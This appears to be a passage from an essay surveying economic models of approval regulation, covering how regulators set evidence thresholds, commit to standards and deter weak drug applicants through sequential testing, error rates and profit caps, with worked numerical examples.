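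Test costs can quickly change the answer. Suppose each test in the running example costs 1/5. An applicant that needs two more passes than fails would spend 0.33 on average for a 26% chance of approval, so it does not test. An applicant that needs only one pass will run a single test, and the approver gets the same gain of 6 as at the start of the example, slightly reduced by the delay. But an approver that cannot commit will require another test after the first pass, because approving then is worth 0.16 to it, while testing once more before deciding is worth 0.78. Applicants who foresee this do not test. They would test if the approver committed to accepting one pass, or under applicant authority.

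The case for applicant authority depends on giving the applicant's profit the same weight as the approver's gain. In the continuous model, an approver that represents patients gains nothing from the arrangement, so it would have no reason to choose it. The result does show that demanding more evidence can leave everyone with less, and that this is most likely where evidence is expensive.

### Prices and drug approval

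Henry and Ottaviani match their arrangements to stages in American drug regulation. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which judged drugs on the information suppliers presented. The council could decline to endorse a drug but could not ask for more research, so its role was close to applicant authority. The system under the 1938 act resembled the case without commitment, and the system after the 1962 amendments resembled approver commitment.

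A drug's price also moves money from patients to the company. A higher price makes the company more eager to do research, but it makes patients, or the doctors acting for them, harder to persuade, because the drug has to work better to be worth the money. The price doesn't change the planner's preferred outcome, since it is only a transfer. Above some price, the patients' veto becomes so strict that applicant authority gives the better combined result.

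How much research the company does also depends on who sets the price and when. If the company names its price when it applies, it can capture all the benefit to patients, so it does exactly the research Wald's planner would want, whoever has authority over approval. If patients name the price at that point, they will pay nothing for research the company has already done, so the company will do none.

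The advice changes again if the regulator counts the cost of research in its own objective. When the drug's price is low, companies do too little research, so the regulator should still commit to a lenient threshold. If the price is high, they do too much, and the regulator should discourage them by committing to a stricter threshold than it would later want. Henry and Ottaviani mention the roughly 1,000 immunotherapy trials that were under way in 2017 and competing for patients. For drugs with poor prospects, the regulator should block research altogether, which Henry and Ottaviani compare to the FDA's power to stop a company from starting trials in humans. Of 1,410 applications to start such trials in 2013, the FDA put 8.9% on hold, and it later allowed about half of those.

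So a regulator that follows this view has to know whether companies are doing too little research or too much, and whose costs it is supposed to count. It cannot assume that leniency will produce more useful evidence.

### Persuasion by stopping

Brocas and Carrillo (2007) modelled stopping as a means of influence before Henry and Ottaviani did. In their paper, *Influence through Ignorance*, someone produces evidence one piece at a time, all of it public, and gains influence only by choosing when to stop. Henry and Ottaviani describe their applicant-authority case as the continuous-time version of that model, with research costs and discounting added.

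Such an applicant has a lot of freedom. Morris and Strack, in *The Wald Problem and the Equivalence of Sequential Sampling and Static Information Costs* (2019), show that with two states, any spread of final posteriors that averages to the prior can result from some stopping rule. The expected cost depends only on where the posteriors end up. If *p* is a posterior, define

F(*p*) = (2*p* − 1) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

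The function F is zero at *p* = 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The expected research time is proportional to the average of F over the final posteriors minus F at the prior. In the running example, any way of testing that ends at a posterior of either 87% or 2.6% takes 2.9 tests on average.

This lets an approver treat a long series of tests as a single experiment that costs the applicant more the more it reveals. Raising the threshold from 63% to 87% is then equivalent to requiring a more expensive experiment. The equivalence is exact only if each unit of research time costs the same. If there is a deadline or costs rise over time, two stopping rules with the same average length can differ in cost, because testing under one of them sometimes continues for much longer.

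An applicant might also try to blur its results by reporting them in vague categories or delayed batches. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, give an applicant both options and find that it does best to reveal everything and persuade only by choosing when to stop. The approver in their model knows the reporting policy and accounts for it, so blurring slows the approver's learning, and the delay hurts the applicant. They also find that no blurred policy can reach a given spread of final posteriors in less expected time than full openness.

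Their result requires that the cost of delay rises at a constant or increasing rate, that the applicant has no private knowledge beyond the results so far, and that the public never learns faster than full openness would allow. Most importantly, the applicant has to commit to its reporting policy. An approver can therefore take some comfort from the result when an applicant announces quarterly summaries and sticks to them, but none when an applicant looks at a result before deciding whether to report it.

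Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome of their model would be the same if only the applicant saw the results, instead of everyone seeing them, provided the applicant could prove whichever results it chose to disclose and the approver knew how long the research had lasted. An approver that knows a company ran five tests and sees evidence of three passes can work out that the other two failed. If it doesn't know the number of tests, it can't tell whether the company passed all three tests it ran or three out of ten.

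### When the applicant knows more

The shared prior is harder to defend, because a company usually knows things about its product that the regulator does not. In *A Theory of Approval Regulation*, Carpenter and Ting (2004) model a firm that is either slightly more or slightly less confident in its product, and the regulator cannot tell which. The firm can run up to two public experiments, each of which succeeds or fails, and can submit or withdraw the product along the way. Experiments and submissions both cost money.

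When the firm knows something the regulator doesn't, the order of the results starts to matter. In one of their equilibria, the more confident firm submits straight after a first success. A firm that runs a second experiment after a first success reveals that it is the less confident type, and the regulator will refuse its product if that experiment fails. A firm that fails first and then succeeds also has one success and one failure, but the regulator will approve its product at least some of the time. A Bayesian who looked only at the results would treat the two records alike. The decision to continue is also evidence, because the firm bases it partly on its private knowledge.

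The two models also differ on the effect of research costs. In Henry and Ottaviani's, high costs only discourage applicants, which is bad for the approver. In Carpenter and Ting's, they discourage the less confident firms most, and the regulator prefers costs high enough that such a firm withdraws after one failure. The regulator also tends to benefit from a relatively low quality standard, since a high one leads it to refuse some good products. Carpenter and Ting treat low testing costs as a sign of a large or experienced firm. Large firms do better when they submit early, while small firms do better after long testing, because their willingness to pay for it makes them more credible.

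*Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026) studies a more extreme version. Its main case is drug approval, and its other cases include the certification of AI systems. Some applicants know that their product is bad. A good product produces a conclusive favourable result at some random time, and a bad one never does. When the approver can't commit to a policy in advance, some applicants with bad products leave at the start and others drop out gradually. The rest stay because the approver sometimes approves a product without waiting for the favourable result. The approver's confidence keeps falling, because the continued lack of a result lowers it more than the departure of bad applicants raises it.

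If the approver cannot commit to refusing every product without a favourable result by a fixed date, a shorter review makes it worse off in this model, because fewer bad applicants drop out before the review ends. An approver that can commit to this deters applicants who know their products are bad from applying at all. Honryo finds that this can be the better policy when good products yield results quickly enough. If results are slow, the strict deadline may deter good applicants too.

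This commitment is to be tough, whereas Henry and Ottaviani's is to be lenient, because the approver has a different worry in each case. If applicants know no more than the approver does, the main danger is that they stop testing too soon. If many of them know that their products are bad, the approver would like those applicants to stop testing or, preferably, never start.

### What the approver has to know about costs

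To plan for when the applicant will stop, the approver needs to know what testing costs the applicant and what approval is worth to it. In the running example, the approver should ask for two passes if a test costs 1/24 and for one if it costs 1/5. Companies have little reason to reveal the cost of testing or the value of approval honestly.

However, one of the two possible mistakes loses much more than the other. An approver that asks for two passes when tests are expensive gets no applications and forgoes a gain of about 6. If it asks for only one when tests are cheap, it gains 7 instead of 43. It should therefore ask for two unless it is at least 86% sure that tests are expensive. A rough idea of what tests cost may be enough to choose a sensible threshold, though this depends on the numbers.

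Adusumilli and Vemulapati propose a rule that doesn't require the regulator to predict when the company will stop. The regulator sets a minimum for the expected social benefit of an experiment, and the company can design any experiment that meets it. The regulator doesn't need to know the company's costs or preferences, but it cannot lower its demands just for the applicants who would otherwise quit. The rule may therefore suit a regulator that deals with many kinds of company, but may be a poor choice when the regulator knows the costs well and good products are scarce.

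## The view that approval thresholds should change as testing goes on

An approver that asks every applicant for the same lead has to choose between approving more bad products and losing good ones whose applicants give up after an unlucky first test. McClellan avoids much of this loss by having the approver start with a strict threshold and lower it only for applicants whose results are so poor that they are about to quit.

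### Why a constant threshold is not the best

McClellan starts from a model much like Henry and Ottaviani's. The approver can commit to any rule, including one that depends on the whole history of results, but cannot pay the applicant. The applicant can walk away at any time.

Suppose each test again costs the applicant 1/24, and the approver requires a lead of three passes over fails. After one fail, the applicant would need four more passes than fails from then on, so it quits. The approver gets nothing from a product whose applicant has quit, so it loses nothing by offering a lower threshold at that point. If it now requires a lead of two, continuing is just worthwhile for the applicant, and a product that reaches that lead has an 87% chance of being good. Products that never fall behind still need a lead of three.

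The table compares the rules for 100 products, with the same 1% penalty for each test's delay as before.

| Lead required | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Approver's gain | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 28.2 | 4.1 | 42.8 | 20.1 |
| 3 throughout | 22.6 | 0.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 |
| 3, falling to 2 once fails outnumber passes | 28.2 | 1.6 | 49.3 | 15.4 |
| 4, falling to 2 once fails outnumber passes | 28.2 | 1.0 | 50.3 | 13.0 |

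The falling thresholds let through almost as many good products as a constant lead of two, but fewer than half as many bad ones. Applicants would still prefer the constant lead.

This result depends on the applicant's freedom to quit partway through testing. McClellan shows that if the applicant could quit only before the first test, a constant threshold would still be best. The approver would set it low enough to get the applicant to start.

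### How the threshold falls

In the continuous model, the threshold stays constant until the evidence falls to the level at which the applicant would quit. Each time the evidence then reaches a new low, the approver lowers the threshold just enough to keep the applicant testing. If the evidence recovers, the threshold stays where it is. If the evidence gets so bad that keeping the applicant testing would take too large a concession, the approver refuses the product.

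The approver therefore has to keep track of two things, the current evidence and the lowest point it has reached. Here is one path under the rule that starts at three and falls to two:

| Test | Result | Lead | Chance that the product is good | Lowest lead so far | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 1 | 63% | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Fail | 0 | 30% | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Fail | −1 | 10% | −1 | 2 |
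| 4 | Pass | 0 | 30% | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | Pass | 1 | 63% | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | Fail | 0 | 30% | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | Pass | 1 | 63% | −1 | 2 |
| 8 | Pass | 2 | 87% | −1 | 2 |

The approver says yes after the eighth test. With a constant lead of three, the applicant would have quit after the third.

A product that passes its first two tests also has an 87% chance of being good, but its applicant has to keep testing. Anscombe's argument implies that the approver should look only at the posterior, and so treat the two products alike. Here the approver treats them differently because only the applicant that fell behind needed a promise to persuade it to keep testing.

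McClellan finds that the approver does better to spread the concession out than to set a very low threshold after bad news and raise it again if the results improve. The approver does this by keeping the threshold as steady as it can and moving it only when the applicant would otherwise leave.

As a result, products approved after long testing are bad more often than products approved quickly. In the example, about 3.5% of the products approved at a lead of three are bad, compared with 13% of those approved at a lead of two. With a constant threshold, the share of bad products would be the same however long the testing took.

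Another is that the best thresholds, expressed as posteriors, no longer depend on the prior, whereas the best constant threshold does. A less promising product just starts closer to the point where the threshold begins to fall.

### Second trials on the same terms

An approver can lower its overall threshold without changing the standard for any single trial. Suppose a trial succeeds if the product gets three passes ahead and fails if it falls one behind. A product that fails its first trial is therefore one behind overall. If the approver allows a second trial on the same terms, the product needs three more passes than fails in that trial, which gives it an overall lead of two. The third row of the first table shows this rule. McClellan uses the same reasoning to explain why regulators let companies run another trial after a failed one and approve the drug if it succeeds.

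The approver still has to count the failed trial when judging the product. The second trial alone would suggest a 96% chance that the product is good, but both trials together suggest an 87% chance.

McClellan also points to Alzheimer's drugs. After many failed trials had discouraged companies from investing, the FDA proposed in 2018 to drop one of the criteria for a successful trial. This fits the theory only loosely, because the failures involved many different drugs, and the lower standard also helped companies that had not yet had a failed trial. An earlier version of McClellan's paper covered a closer case, in which two applicants with related products apply one after the other. If good products are rare enough, the approver sets a lower threshold for the second applicant after refusing the first.

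### A fast track for confident applicants

A company may have learned something about its drug from laboratory or animal studies that the approver never saw. McClellan adds this to the model by making some applicants confident and others doubtful. The approver cannot tell them apart, so it offers two tracks and lets each applicant choose.

The ordinary track has a falling threshold like the one above. The fast track can start with a lower threshold, but it also has a failure level. If the evidence drops to that level, the threshold jumps to the point where a doubtful applicant would quit at once, but the approver does not refuse the product. The threshold then falls gradually if the evidence reaches new lows.

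Suppose confident applicants have a 50% chance that their product is good, and doubtful ones have a 10% chance. The fast track requires one pass, and an applicant loses its place the first time it fails. A confident applicant has a 50% chance of failing and a doubtful one has a 74% chance, so the expected penalty is larger for the doubtful one.

After a failed test, the chance that the product is good drops to 20% for the confident applicant and 2.7% for the doubtful one. If the threshold then rises to a lead of two, continuing is worth about 0.08 to the confident applicant, but the doubtful one expects to lose money and leaves. Raising the threshold therefore punishes a doubtful applicant that pretended to be confident as much as a refusal would, but still lets a confident applicant that was unlucky continue.

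This is not enough to make doubtful applicants honest. A doubtful applicant would still pass the first test with probability 26%, so the fast track is worth about 0.22 to it after the cost of the test. It will lie unless the ordinary track is worth at least as much. The approver can make the fast track less generous or the ordinary track more attractive. McClellan notes that the second option may mean approving some products on the ordinary track that the approver would rather refuse.

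In this model, higher testing costs always hurt the approver when applicants have no private information. When applicants do have it, higher costs can help the approver by making it more expensive for an applicant who doubts its product to pretend otherwise. McClellan sees this as a reason to have companies, rather than the government, pay for trials. The approver also does better when applicants know for certain whether their products are good than when they know nothing beyond the shared prior, because it could offer them all the same falling threshold and those with bad products would quit sooner.

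### How far accelerated approval fits

McClellan compares the fast track to the FDA's expedited programmes, including accelerated approval, which began in 1992. A company applies before its clinical trials start, faces a lower standard of evidence, and can lose its place if later results are poor. A model with a single decision-maker would not explain why a lower standard should come with this risk of removal.

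The comparison is weaker on timing. In the model, an applicant loses its place on the fast track before approval, and approval ends the process. Under accelerated approval, the drug can already be on sale when the company runs the trial meant to verify its benefit, so a failed trial may mean taking the drug away from patients who are using it.

The FDA's programmes are also for serious conditions that lack good treatments, whereas McClellan's fast track selects companies that are confident in their drugs. In the model, an applicant that fails on the fast track then faces a higher threshold than the approver would otherwise choose. If failure only returned applicants to the ordinary standard, a doubtful company would have little to lose by trying the fast track first, unless applying was expensive. This matters for McClellan's proposal to extend such programmes to less serious conditions,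 because the seriousness of the disease would no longer limit who could apply.

### Letting the applicant design the trial

Adusumilli and Vemulapati also end up with an approval threshold that falls over time, but they leave it to the company to propose one. Before the trial starts, the company submits a plan for assigning patients to treatments and for when to stop. The regulator accepts any plan whose expected social benefit is at least some minimum, V₀. If *m* is the estimated advantage of the new drug over the existing treatment when the trial ends (the posterior mean), the condition is

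average of max(*m*, 0) ≥ V₀

The maximum appears because the regulator approves the drug if *m* is positive and otherwise refuses it, which gives a benefit of zero. A natural choice for V₀ is the benefit that a conventional trial of the usual size would produce under the same prior.

The company's best plan has an upper boundary for *m*, at which it stops and gets approval, and a lower one, at which it gives up. Both move towards zero as the trial goes on. The upper boundary is never further from zero than the lower one, because the company gets a fixed benefit from approval however well the drug works. The upper boundary reaches zero after a finite time, and from then on any positive estimate is enough for approval.

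The threshold falls for a different reason than in McClellan's model, where a product is either good or bad. Here a drug's advantage can be any size, and most drugs have an advantage close to zero. If a long trial has not produced a clear result, the true advantage is probably small in either direction, so a wrong decision does little harm. The low threshold late in the trial also gives the company a reason to keep funding the trial. But a drug approved when its estimated advantage is exactly zero is as likely to be worse than the existing treatment as better, and anyone who pays extra for it is likely to get little in return.

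Adusumilli and Vemulapati tested the rule on a million simulated trials. They used a conventional trial of 300 patients, the median for late-stage trials, costing $41,000 per patient. The prior came from a large database of past trials and was centred on zero. They set the fixed benefit of approval at $46.3 million by dividing Tetenov's estimate of the full value of an approved drug, $802 million, by the square root of 300. This benefit is the least certain input, though halving or doubling it barely moved the boundaries.

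The simulated trials used about 156 patients on average, 48% fewer than the 300 in the conventional trial, for the same expected benefit. This would save a company nearly $6 million. About 86% of the simulated trials stopped before reaching 300 patients.

Part of this saving comes from stopping early, which trials with planned interim looks can already do. The conventional trial in the comparison approves any drug with a positive estimate, without the usual significance test, so it does not represent current FDA practice. Most of the saving goes to companies. If the regulator instead kept the average trial at 300 patients and used the improvement to increase social benefit, that benefit would rise by only 3.2%.

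The rule also requires the company to stick to its plan. In the running example, a company could offer to test until it is three passes ahead or two behind. The approver would gain 50.8 per 100 products under that plan. But after one fail the company would rather quit, and if every company did so, the approver's gain would fall to 41.1. Adusumilli and Vemulapati assume the company can fully commit to its design. The FDA can't force a company to continue a trial, which is the problem McClellan's falling threshold is meant to solve.

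The two sides must also agree on the prior. Adusumilli and Vemulapati argue that past trials can supply one, and that companies have to disclose what they know before late-stage trials begin. They accept that past trials are a better guide for drugs in established classes than for new kinds of treatment. Companies with new kinds of drugs are also the most likely to know something the regulator does not, and McClellan's fast track may suit them better.

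### Learning after approval

All of these rules treat approval as final. An approver that can withdraw a product later has another reason to approve it sooner.

Suppose the approver can run one free test a tenth of the way through a product's life on the market, and withdraw the product if it fails. Approving after a single pass is then worth 0.73 to the approver, compared with 0.16 if it could never withdraw the product. Making the applicant run a second test before approval is worth only slightly more, at 0.78. If the test on the market comes halfway through the product's life, approving after a single pass is worth 0.47, because a bad product does harm for longer.

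Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, work out how to combine standards for approval and withdrawal. In their model, the approver sets both standards in advance and the firm decides when to give up testing. The firm earns the same income from a good product as from a bad one, so it would never withdraw a product voluntarily.

The best standards for approval and withdrawal depend on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If this benefit is large, the firm tests less than is best for society. The approver should then approve more readily and withdraw more slowly than it would if it controlled the testing. Slow withdrawal is another way to reward the firm for continuing to test. If the benefit to others is small, the firm tests too much, and both standards should be stricter. Henry and colleagues find that when the approver can also make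 firms pay for harm, it should use this liability to discourage excess testing and leave the standards at their ideal levels.

Henry and colleagues apply this to COVID-19 vaccines, where the benefit to others was very large. Their model supports early approval and protection from lawsuits, and several governments promised vaccine companies legal indemnity. But they also note that monitoring drugs after approval is difficult, which prevents regulators from withdrawing them in time. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study approvals that are expensive to undo and work out when a regulator should commit not to reconsider them.

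### Capture, threats and broken promises

A regulator that lowers its standard when a company's results disappoint may appear to have been captured by that company. Adusumilli and Vemulapati list three drugs, including the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, that the FDA approved even though the evidence of benefit was limited by the conventional standard. The justification in each case was the urgent need for treatments, which differs from McClellan's reason for a lower threshold.

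An approver following McClellan's basic rule can defend itself by announcing the schedule of thresholds before testing starts and applying it to everyone. It also never approves a product it expects to do more harm than good. A captured regulator could break either condition. A fast track weakens the defence, because the approver may then have to approve some products below its own break-even point to keep applicants honest.

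Applicants may also threaten to quit without intending to. The approver has to know what tests cost to recognise a bluff, and Adusumilli and Vemulapati note that a company can exaggerate its costs to get easier terms. If tests in the running example really cost 1/30, an applicant one fail behind would continue even with a required lead of three. Lowering the threshold to two would then be unnecessary, but it would reduce the approver's gain only from 50.8 to 49.3. Refusing to lower it when tests really cost 1/24 would reduce the gain from 49.3 to 41.1. With these numbers, the approver should usually give in, provided it lowers the threshold only after the bad result and only by the amount it announced.

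The promise is hardest to keep once the applicant has recovered. When a product that fell behind gets two passes ahead, the approver would gain 0.28 more by making the applicant continue to a lead of four than by approving at once. About 6 in every 100 products reach this point, so breaking the promise for all of them would gain the approver a little under 2 per 100 products. If later applicants then stopped trusting the approver, they would again give up after one fail, and the approver's gain per 100 products would fall from 49.3 to 42.0, the same as without commitment.

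McClellan defends the assumption of commitment by arguing that the FDA judges so many drugs that it has good reason to keep its promises. The basic falling threshold does not require formal commitment, since McClellan finds an equilibrium without it that has the same outcome. The menu with a fast track does require commitment, and a body that judges only a few products a year has less future business to lose by breaking its promises.

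## The view that fixed error rates keep weak applicants away

McClellan's falling thresholds keep applicants testing, but an approver may also want to stop applicants who know their products are bad from applying at all. A limit on the false approval rate can do this if the approver sets it low enough and keeps to it. Statisticians first defended such limits as a way to stop repeated looks at the data from producing too many false positives.

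### Planned looks at the data

Statisticians correct for repeated testing by having the company announce before the trial how often it will analyse the data and what p-value it needs each time. The thresholds are strict enough that a worthless drug has a 5% chance of a false positive across all the analyses (2.5% in the company's favour), instead of 14% with five unadjusted analyses.

Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same threshold at every look. For five equally spaced looks, it is a p-value of 0.0158. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a threshold that starts out extremely strict and then relaxes. At look *k* of five, their rule requires the difference between the treatments to exceed 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors. The threshold is 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last, compared with 1.96 for a trial with a single analysis.

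| Look | Pocock: p-value needed | O'Brien-Fleming: p-value needed | Error used so far, Pocock type | Error used so far, O'Brien-Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 1.5% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 2.6% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0226 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0413 | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that uses it and runs to the end needs about 21% more patients than a trial with a single analysis to have the same 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires only about 3% more.

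A company has to choose its boundary before it sees the data, because otherwise it would pick one that its result had passed. In the lymphoma trial that Pocock used as an illustration, the p-value at the fifth look was 0.039, which fails Pocock's threshold of 0.0158 but just passes the O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 0.0413.

The last two columns of the table come from *alpha spending*, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983 (alpha is the statistician's name for the permitted error rate). The company commits to a curve that gives the total error allowed by the time any given share of the data is in. At each look, it sets the threshold so that the chance of a first false positive at that look equals the increase in the allowance since the previous one. The company no longer has to fix the number and dates of the looks in advance. If the second look comes when half the data are in,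 instead of two fifths, the O'Brien-Fleming type of curve allows a total error of 0.3% instead of 0.08%. The guarantee depends on the company not timing its looks according to the results so far.

A fixed error rate gives the approver a false approval rate that holds whatever its prior. But the rate applies to each bad product tested, so the approver can't tell from it how many bad products companies will test. If they test 1,000 worthless drugs at 2.5%, about 25 will succeed.

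### Cost divided by profit

Tetenov makes the number of bad applications depend on the error rate. Suppose a company knows that its drug is worthless. A trial costs *c*, approval is worth *b*, and the false approval rate is *α*. The company expects to gain *αb* − *c* from the trial, so it will stay away if

*α* < *c*/*b*

If the trial costs $50 million and approval would bring a profit of $1 billion, the highest error rate that deters the company is 5%. For a company that would make a profit of $10 billion, it is 0.5%. A single trial at the usual 2.5% would therefore lose the first company $25 million on average but earn the second $200 million.

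A rate below *c*/*b* keeps out no more bad products, because their applicants already stay away at *c*/*b*, and it makes good products more likely to fail. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov 2014) presents this as a better justification for significance tests than the usual ones. Under those, a 5% test is right when a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false refusal if each carries a fixed penalty, or 102 times as bad if the penalty grows with the size of the mistake.

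The running example shows the same effect if applicants know whether their products are good. When the approver requires one pass, an applicant with a bad product has a 20% chance of passing a test that again costs 1/24 of the benefit, so all 70 such applicants apply and 14 succeed. When the approver requires passes to lead fails by two, an applicant with a bad product has a 4% chance of passing twice in a row and expects to spend 5% of the benefit on tests even if it stops at the first fail, so none apply. Ignoring delay, the approver's gain rises from 18 to 60.

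If there were 700 bad products instead of 70, requiring one pass would lose 360 instead of gaining 18, while requiring a lead of two would still gain 60. This is why Tetenov's rule appeals to an approver who has no idea how many products are bad. The rule is *minimax*, meaning it makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be, which here is a payoff of zero. An approver with a prior would always choose a more lenient test, accepting some slightly bad products in exchange for more good ones. Its best test approaches Tetenov's as the share of bad products in its prior approaches 100%. A prior is hard to form where testing rules are already in force, because nobody sees the applications those rules have deterred.

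### What happens when applicants can try again

Someone who has set the false approval rate for one trial might worry that a company will run ten. Tetenov (2017), in the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, answers that if one attempt at full cost is unprofitable, so are many. Each attempt that the company starts adds *αb* − *c* to its expected profit. If it may try up to *n* times, stopping at the first success, it makes (1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ)/*α* attempts on average, and its expected profit is

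(*αb* − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ)/*α*

The second factor is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether *α* is above or below *c*/*b*. The approver does not need to limit retries, and allowing them helps a company whose good drug failed by chance the first time.

The conclusion changes if a retry is cheap. In the example of a $50 million trial with a profit of $1 billion and a 5% test, a company with a worthless drug just breaks even on average. If the company can retry once after a failure, and the retry costs $1 million, it has a 5% chance of making $1 billion, for an expected gain of $49 million. The first trial fails 95% of the time, so the option to retry raises the company's expected profit from zero to about $47 million. If it can retry without limit at the same price, it will continue until it succeeds, after 19 retries on average, and its expected profit will be $931 million.

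To deter this company, the approver would have to lower the error rate for each attempt to about 2.6% if it allows two attempts, and to about 0.1% if it sets no limit. With no limit, the required rate depends largely on the cost of the cheap attempt and hardly at all on the $50 million first trial.

In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a similar conclusion about studies that test several hypotheses at once. If research costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is needed. If all the costs are fixed, the approver should control the average error, for example by dividing the permitted rate by the number of hypotheses. For two attempts this would give 2.5%, almost the same as the 2.6% above.

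Another look at data a company already holds costs very little, so there is an economic as well as a statistical reason to limit the total error across all looks. Planned looks also let a company quit before paying for the whole trial. Suppose a trial has five stages costing $10 million each, and approval is worth $1.5 billion. With a 2.5% false approval rate, a company with a worthless drug would lose $12.5 million on average by completing the trial. But under Pocock's boundary it has a 0.79% chance of success at the first look. That chance is worth $11.9 million, more than the stage costs, so the company could pay for one stage and leave if it failed. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary rules out this gamble, though the company could still save money by leaving after poor early results. The false approval rate therefore has to be compared with what a company with a worthless drug would actually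 spend.

### Contracts that a bad product cannot profit from

Tetenov's approver has to know what approval is worth to each company. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by letting the approver limit the company's profit as well as decide on approval. The company pays for a trial and receives a licence to earn up to an amount that depends on the result. The approver accepts any schedule of licences the company proposes, as long as the average licence for a worthless product is no larger than the cost of the trial.

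In the running example, a bad product passes one test 20% of the time, and the test costs 1/24. The approver could therefore allow a profit of up to 5/24 after a single pass, about a fifth of what full approval is worth. A bad product passes two tests out of two only 4% of the time, and two tests cost 1/12, so the approver could allow a profit of up to 25/12. That is more than the product can earn, so two passes would in effect bring full approval.

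A company with a good drug does best by proposing an all-or-nothing licence. If it expects to earn *R* and the trial costs *C*, it will choose the most powerful test with a false approval rate of *C*/*R*. A company that expects $1 billion from a $50 million trial will propose a 5% test. One that expects $10 billion from the same trial will propose a 0.5% test, because a 5% test would entitle it to only $1 billion. Each company therefore chooses Tetenov's rate without telling the approver what its market is worth.

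Bates and colleagues prove that a menu of contracts gives the best worst-case result if and only if no worthless product can make an expected profit from it. If one could, enough worthless products might apply to leave the approver worse off than if it refused everyone. In their example, a trial costs $10 million, and ineffective drugs have a 5% chance of approval and effective drugs an 80% chance. If approval brings a profit of $1 billion and there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective. If the profit is $100 million, companies that know their drugs are ineffective don't apply, and all the approved drugs are effective.

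The FDA does not cap profits, so Bates and colleagues ask instead whether its existing standards would deter a company from seeking approval for a placebo. They assume that the final trials cost $50 million in total. They chose a low figure because a company that knew its drug was ineffective would choose small, cheap trials.

| Standard | Chance that a placebo is approved | Expected result with $1 billion profit | Expected result with $10 billion profit |
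|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 |
| Two trials, either one significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million |

Under the two-trial standard, a company testing a placebo would need a profit of $80 billion from approval to break even if it always paid for both trials. If it ran them in sequence and dropped the second when the first failed, it would spend about $26 million on average, and the break-even profit would fall to $41 billion. Very few drugs earn that much, so the ordinary standard looks safe.

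The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' refusal to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which make it less attractive to seek approval for a drug that does not work. A company also seldom knows for certain that its drug is worthless. Bates and colleagues reply that companies have an almost endless supply of abandoned drug candidates, which a loose standard could make worth testing.

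### Applicants that are unsure or cautious

A company that thinks its drug is probably worthless may still run a trial because there is a small chance the drug works. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) works out what an approver can infer from such a company's decision to apply.

In the earlier example, a trial costs $50 million and approval brings a $1 billion profit. If the false approval rate is 2.5% and an effective drug has an 80% chance of success, a company that is indifferent to risk will run the trial unless it is more than 97% sure that the drug is worthless. If every applicant were that doubtful, 48% of the approved drugs would be worthless. That is the maximum share, and the approver can calculate it without a prior of its own.

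The approver in the running example can tolerate up to 40% bad products among its approvals. To guarantee this, it would need a false approval rate of about 2.1%, with the other numbers unchanged. Tetenov's rule gives 5%, so the test must be stricter when companies are unsure about their products than when they know the truth. Tetenov also studied unsure applicants and found that cost divided by profit was still the right false approval rate, but he assumed that approving a slightly harmful drug does only slight harm. Shi and colleagues count every bad approval equally.

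An application from a company that dislikes risk is more reassuring to the approver, because such a company needs more confidence in its drug before it pays for a trial. Shi and colleagues estimate the effect for a company with $5 billion, a trial that costs $200 million, and a drug that would earn $25 billion if it works but only $800 million if it doesn't. With a single trial at the 0.5% level, worthless drugs make up at most 39% of approvals if companies are indifferent to risk and at most 23% if they are very cautious. At the 5% level, these limits rise to 89% and 78%, because the chance of earning $25 billion makes it worth testing a drug that will almost certainly fail.

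For drugs that earn $1 billion, even the 5% level keeps the share at or below 20%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA might loosen its standard for less lucrative drugs. An approver that underestimates how cautious companies are could set a standard so strict that nobody applies.

### The best p-value threshold

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets the company choose the size of its trial and counts the good drugs that nobody tests among the approver's mistakes. It defines a critical threshold at which a company testing a drug exactly as good as existing treatments would break even. Below this threshold, every company with a worse drug stays away, so tightening the standard further only loses good drugs. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, whatever the mix of drugs and however much worse a false approval is than a missed good drug.

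An approver could easily misread its records after relaxing a strict threshold. Companies whose drugs are only slightly better than existing ones start to apply, and many of these drugs fail. The failure rate among good drugs that reach a trial can then rise, even though the approver is approving more good drugs.

Hossain and colleagues estimated the critical threshold from public data on three kinds of drug. Median fixed costs were about $648 million for cancer drugs, $141 million for cardiovascular drugs and $886 million for vaccines. Each trial participant added around $130,000 for cancer and cardiovascular drugs and $50,000 for vaccines. The estimated threshold was close to the conventional 0.05 for a drug with roughly the median revenue of its kind. For a cancer drug with a revenue of $5 billion, it was between 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that the conventional threshold discourages applicants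 whose drugs are effective but have modest sales.

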